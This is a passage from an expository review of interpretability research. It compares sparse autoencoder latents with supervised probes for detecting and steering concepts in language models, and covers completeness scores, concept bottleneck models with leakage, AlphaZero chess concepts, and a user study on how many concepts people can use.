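| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from choosing latents by their automatic names. Choosing them with labelled examples instead closed 90% of the gap to the difference in means. Wu and colleagues accept that the names tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. The score for word counts also shows that vocabulary alone was enough to detect most of these concepts.

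A flaw in the labelled examples may favour the supervised methods. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a probe could partly learn to recognise which model wrote a text. The harder negative examples limit this advantage because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

Improving detection did not improve steering. The latents chosen with labels steered slightly worse than those chosen by name, and the linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than either. This fits the earlier distinction between filters and patterns. But even the difference in means scored far below prompting, so adding a direction found with labels was not a competitive way to control these models. The scores also depend heavily on the test. Feature Stories reports average scores above 1.1 with the same kind of direction, but its prompts were already on the theme of the concept.

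### Poor labels and new inputs

An SAE might be more useful when labelled data are scarce or unreliable. A probe on raw activations has to learn thousands of weights, and with few examples it can easily fit noise. If an SAE latent already matches the concept, a probe trained on the latents only has to select that one.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no datasets, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. The team converted Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token to latents, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on those.

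SAEs come in many sizes and levels of sparsity, and picking the best one on the test data would overstate their performance. The team therefore started with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and selected whichever did best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the selected method's AUC on test data improved.

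With plenty of balanced data, the analyst would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average AUC fell slightly. The team then reduced the training data to as few as two examples and, separately, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes did not meaningfully change the average AUC in either case.

When labels are noisy, the team couldn't reliably use validation data to make the choice, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Even when they flipped up to half of the training labels, the SAE probe did no better on average. They made the same comparison on eight datasets with altered inputs, such as translated texts or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and logistic regression generally transferred better. The "living room" latent explains one of the failures, since a latent can be as tied to one language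 as a badly trained probe.

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found that SAE probes did slightly better than baseline probes, and the 2025 team partly reproduced this result by using a weak baseline. When the SAE probe used each latent's highest value over all tokens and the baseline used only the last token, the SAE probe did better on 19.6% of datasets. When the baseline could also use an attention probe, this fell to 8.7%.

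SAE latents did help to find faults in the data. One latent distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mostly to punctuation. The team found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They could also find this with logistic regression, by running it over other text and reading the highest-scoring tokens.

The result was more favourable to SAEs on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where 25% of the labels differed from the majority vote of three language models. Logistic regression could also find some of the errors, but a single latent matched the vote much more often on the sentences with disputed labels. A likely reason is that the regression was trained on the wrong labels, while the SAE was trained without labels. The analyst still needed labels to find this latent, but errors in them could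 affect only the choice of latent and not its direction.

### What the defenders reply

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* underrated SAEs because it relied on automatic names for latents. They instead named latents after tags, such as "baseball", that people attach to their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and computed how well this share predicted each tag. They left out rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

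In Gemma-2-9B, steering with these latents came close to *AxBench*'s LoRA score for several forums, though prompting was better. Dropping the filter that checked the latents' effects on the output made only a modest difference. So latents that matched a tag when the model read text also tended to make it write about that topic, which a good match alone doesn't guarantee.

This comparison is easier for SAEs than *AxBench* was. *AxBench* required steering towards every concept on its list, while Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the best matches and never try the other tags. Their LoRA score also comes from *AxBench*'s concepts rather than the forum tags, which may be easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. The results are good evidence that some SAE directions steer well, but the analyst needs labelled data to find them.

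Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. In both benchmarks, the analyst starts with a concept, such as "basketball player", and has to detect it or steer towards it. The supervised methods learn from examples much like those in the test, whereas an SAE learns only to rebuild activations. A probe trained on labels can also combine every dimension of a layer. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), for example, a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's tests for that property.

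Peng and colleagues also argue that a classifier should do worse on the rebuilt activation, which contains less information than the original. This argument is incomplete because processing can discard information and still make the rest easier to extract, as the dispute over mutual information showed. The results on the 113 datasets are better evidence that SAEs do not make these concepts easier to extract.

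The benchmarks leave out tasks in which the goal is to find out which concept matters. In one example that Peng and colleagues give, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on headlines. They trained an SAE on vectors that represent headlines, selected the latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE. In another example, researchers studied how a model writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. Further interventions supported this. Researchers could have tested for "rabbit" with a probe, but only if they had first guessed that the word mattered.

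An unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection, because researchers can test the resulting hypothesis without the SAE. For example, if a latent leads them to suspect that headlines about surprise attract clicks, they can label headlines for surprise and check.

### Whether discovery finds what is there

An SAE is useful for finding unexpected concepts only if its latents correspond to what the network represents. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct sparsity and number of latents. When some directions were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and TopK recovered 43%.

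The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common directions, because rare ones contribute little to the average error. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where unforeseen failures may also be rare. The artificial data may be harder or easier than real activations, since nobody knows how many directions a language model's layer contains or how they are arranged.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language model activations while keeping some parts of the SAEs fixed at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for how well a language model could explain their latents, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on editing facts in the model, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both.

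One of these baselines is only partly random. Training can move each direction as long as its cosine with its random starting point stays at or above 0.8. A direction of length 1 can then have a learned part of length 0.6, which is enough to respond to a concept. The close scores therefore don't prove that SAE directions are arbitrary, but they do show that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own concepts.

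Klotz and colleagues use human labels to make the test stricter. They match each labelled attribute of a bird photograph, such as a striped belly, to a small group of latents. They first pick the latent that best predicts the label, then look for another that covers the positive examples the first one missed, and stop when the F1 score no longer improves. They then compare pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or striped belly. If the match is right, at least one latent in the group should become active when the stripes appear, and the whole group should be inactive when they disappear.

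Larger SAEs matched the labels better but often responded less reliably to the changed images. With more latents, it is more likely that some will fit the labels by coincidence. Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size. Of the measures they compared, only their own reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. This check needed labels, even though the SAEs were trained without them.

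### Measuring what a list leaves out

A completeness score measures how much of a network's accuracy a list of concepts can recover. Yeh and colleagues proposed the measure for image classifiers. The analyst replaces each activation with its scores on the listed concept directions, trains a function to turn those scores back into an activation, and lets the later layers finish the computation. If A is the network's normal accuracy, A_c the best accuracy from the concept scores and A₀ the accuracy of guessing, then

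completeness = (A_c − A₀) / (A − A₀).

Suppose a network identifies ten kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, and predictions based only on its scores for "striped", "hooved" and a few other concepts are 70% accurate. Guessing gives 10%, so completeness is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The other quarter of the network's advantage over guessing depends on information missing from the concept scores. That information could be a concept nobody listed or part of a listed concept that its direction failed to capture, and completeness alone doesn't show which.

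A high completeness score doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly. In a layer with m dimensions, any m independent directions let the analyst rebuild every activation exactly, so completeness is 1 even if the directions are random. A fair test compares the list of concepts with the same number of random directions. Even then, a direction labelled "striped" that also responds to grass could raise completeness because of the grass.

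### Concept bottleneck models

A designer can force the network to use only the listed concepts, instead of measuring afterwards how much the list covers. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one part of the network gives each labelled concept a score, and a second part predicts the answer from those scores. For birds, the first part might score wing colour and belly pattern, and the second might predict the species. The answer can depend on the image only through the concept scores, so designers don't need to test separately whether the network uses them.

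Koh and colleagues reported that bottleneck models came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks at identifying birds and grading knee X-rays. The accuracy a bottleneck can reach depends on its list of concepts. If two species share every listed attribute, the model can't distinguish them, even with perfect yes-or-no scores.

People can also correct a bottleneck's concept scores by hand. If the model misses a bone spur on an X-ray, a doctor can change that score to "present" and the second part will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections substantially improved accuracy. An ordinary probe can't be used this way, because changing its output has no effect on the network.

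The main drawback of supervised methods is the labelling they require. In the standard design, every training image needs a label for every concept, so 5,000 images and 100 concepts require 500,000 labels. Language models can now propose the concepts, as Peng and colleagues note, and write labelled examples, as in Feature Stories.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) avoids concept labels by building the bottleneck from an SAE. It trains the SAE on CLIP's image vectors, names the latents with words from a large vocabulary, and trains a classifier on the named latents. The naming is possible because CLIP represents images and words in the same space. But the vocabulary is itself a fixed list, so a latent for something the vocabulary has no word for can at best get the name of something similar.

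Bottlenecks can also leak, meaning that the concept scores carry information about things not on the list. Suppose the first part gives "striped" a score of 0.99 for zebras and 0.90 for tigers. Both animals have stripes, but the second part can distinguish them by checking whether the score is above 0.95. Training the two parts together encourages such differences because they reduce the loss when they help with the final answer.

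Leakage makes an incomplete list look complete. It can also make a correction cause an error. If someone sets the tiger's stripes score to 1 because it has stripes, the model will classify it as a zebra. To check for leakage, an analyst can round every score to 0 or 1, retrain the second part and see whether accuracy falls. Some of the fall may not be due to leakage, since a score of 0.6 can express real doubt about a half-hidden belly. Leakage can also raise completeness scores, because they too use graded values.

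### Chess concepts without a name

Chess is a hard case for a fixed list because AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath and colleagues nevertheless found that linear probes could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Labels were easy to produce because ordinary software can calculate properties such as the balance of material for any position. The probes showed that what AlphaZero learned overlaps with human chess knowledge, but they could not reveal anything that human players had no concept for.

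Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for this missing part. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) explains that the concepts in the earlier study describe a single position, while those of Schut and colleagues can describe a sequence of positions. Linear probing can still find them, using positive examples from the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and negative ones from a worse line it had considered. A direction that separates the two sets captures something about the choice, although no person has named it.

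This method is still supervised, but its labels come from the program's decisions instead of a human concept. Many of the resulting directions could be familiar or useless, so Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples and that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Four grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and did better afterwards on new positions of the same kind. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. The result still suggests that experts can learn from a concept they had no word for.

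Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that such cases call for new words. People and AI systems may divide the world differently, so existing words will often fit a system's concepts badly. New words could name machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that people want to teach machines. In one demonstration, they taught a language model a new word that controlled the length of its replies.

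A new word is useful only if people can learn when it applies. They can then label new examples with it, and researchers can train an ordinary probe on those labels. Otherwise, the word only names a direction that remains unexplained. The chess study is more encouraging than the work on controlling reply length, because people had to apply what they had learned to new cases.

### How many concepts people can use

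Longer lists of concepts cover more of what a network does but are harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues show an explanation of a single "bedroom" prediction that adds and subtracts 37 concepts, from +4.2 for "bed" to −0.1 for "flower". They recruited 125 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test how well people cope with such explanations.

Participants recognised an average of 71.7% of the concepts in each image when there were 8 concepts, and 56.8% when there were 32. Most wanted explanations to contain no more than 32 concepts. They correctly predicted the network's output 64.8% of the time with explanations of 8 concepts and 60.0% of the time with example images alone.

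Participants' results varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 to 30 percentage points. If each version of the task had 25 participants, the drop in recognition would be about twice its standard error, and the advantage over examples would be 0.6 times its standard error. The study therefore provides moderately strong evidence that longer lists are harder to use, but little evidence that even a short list of concepts helps people predict a network's behaviour better than a few example images do.
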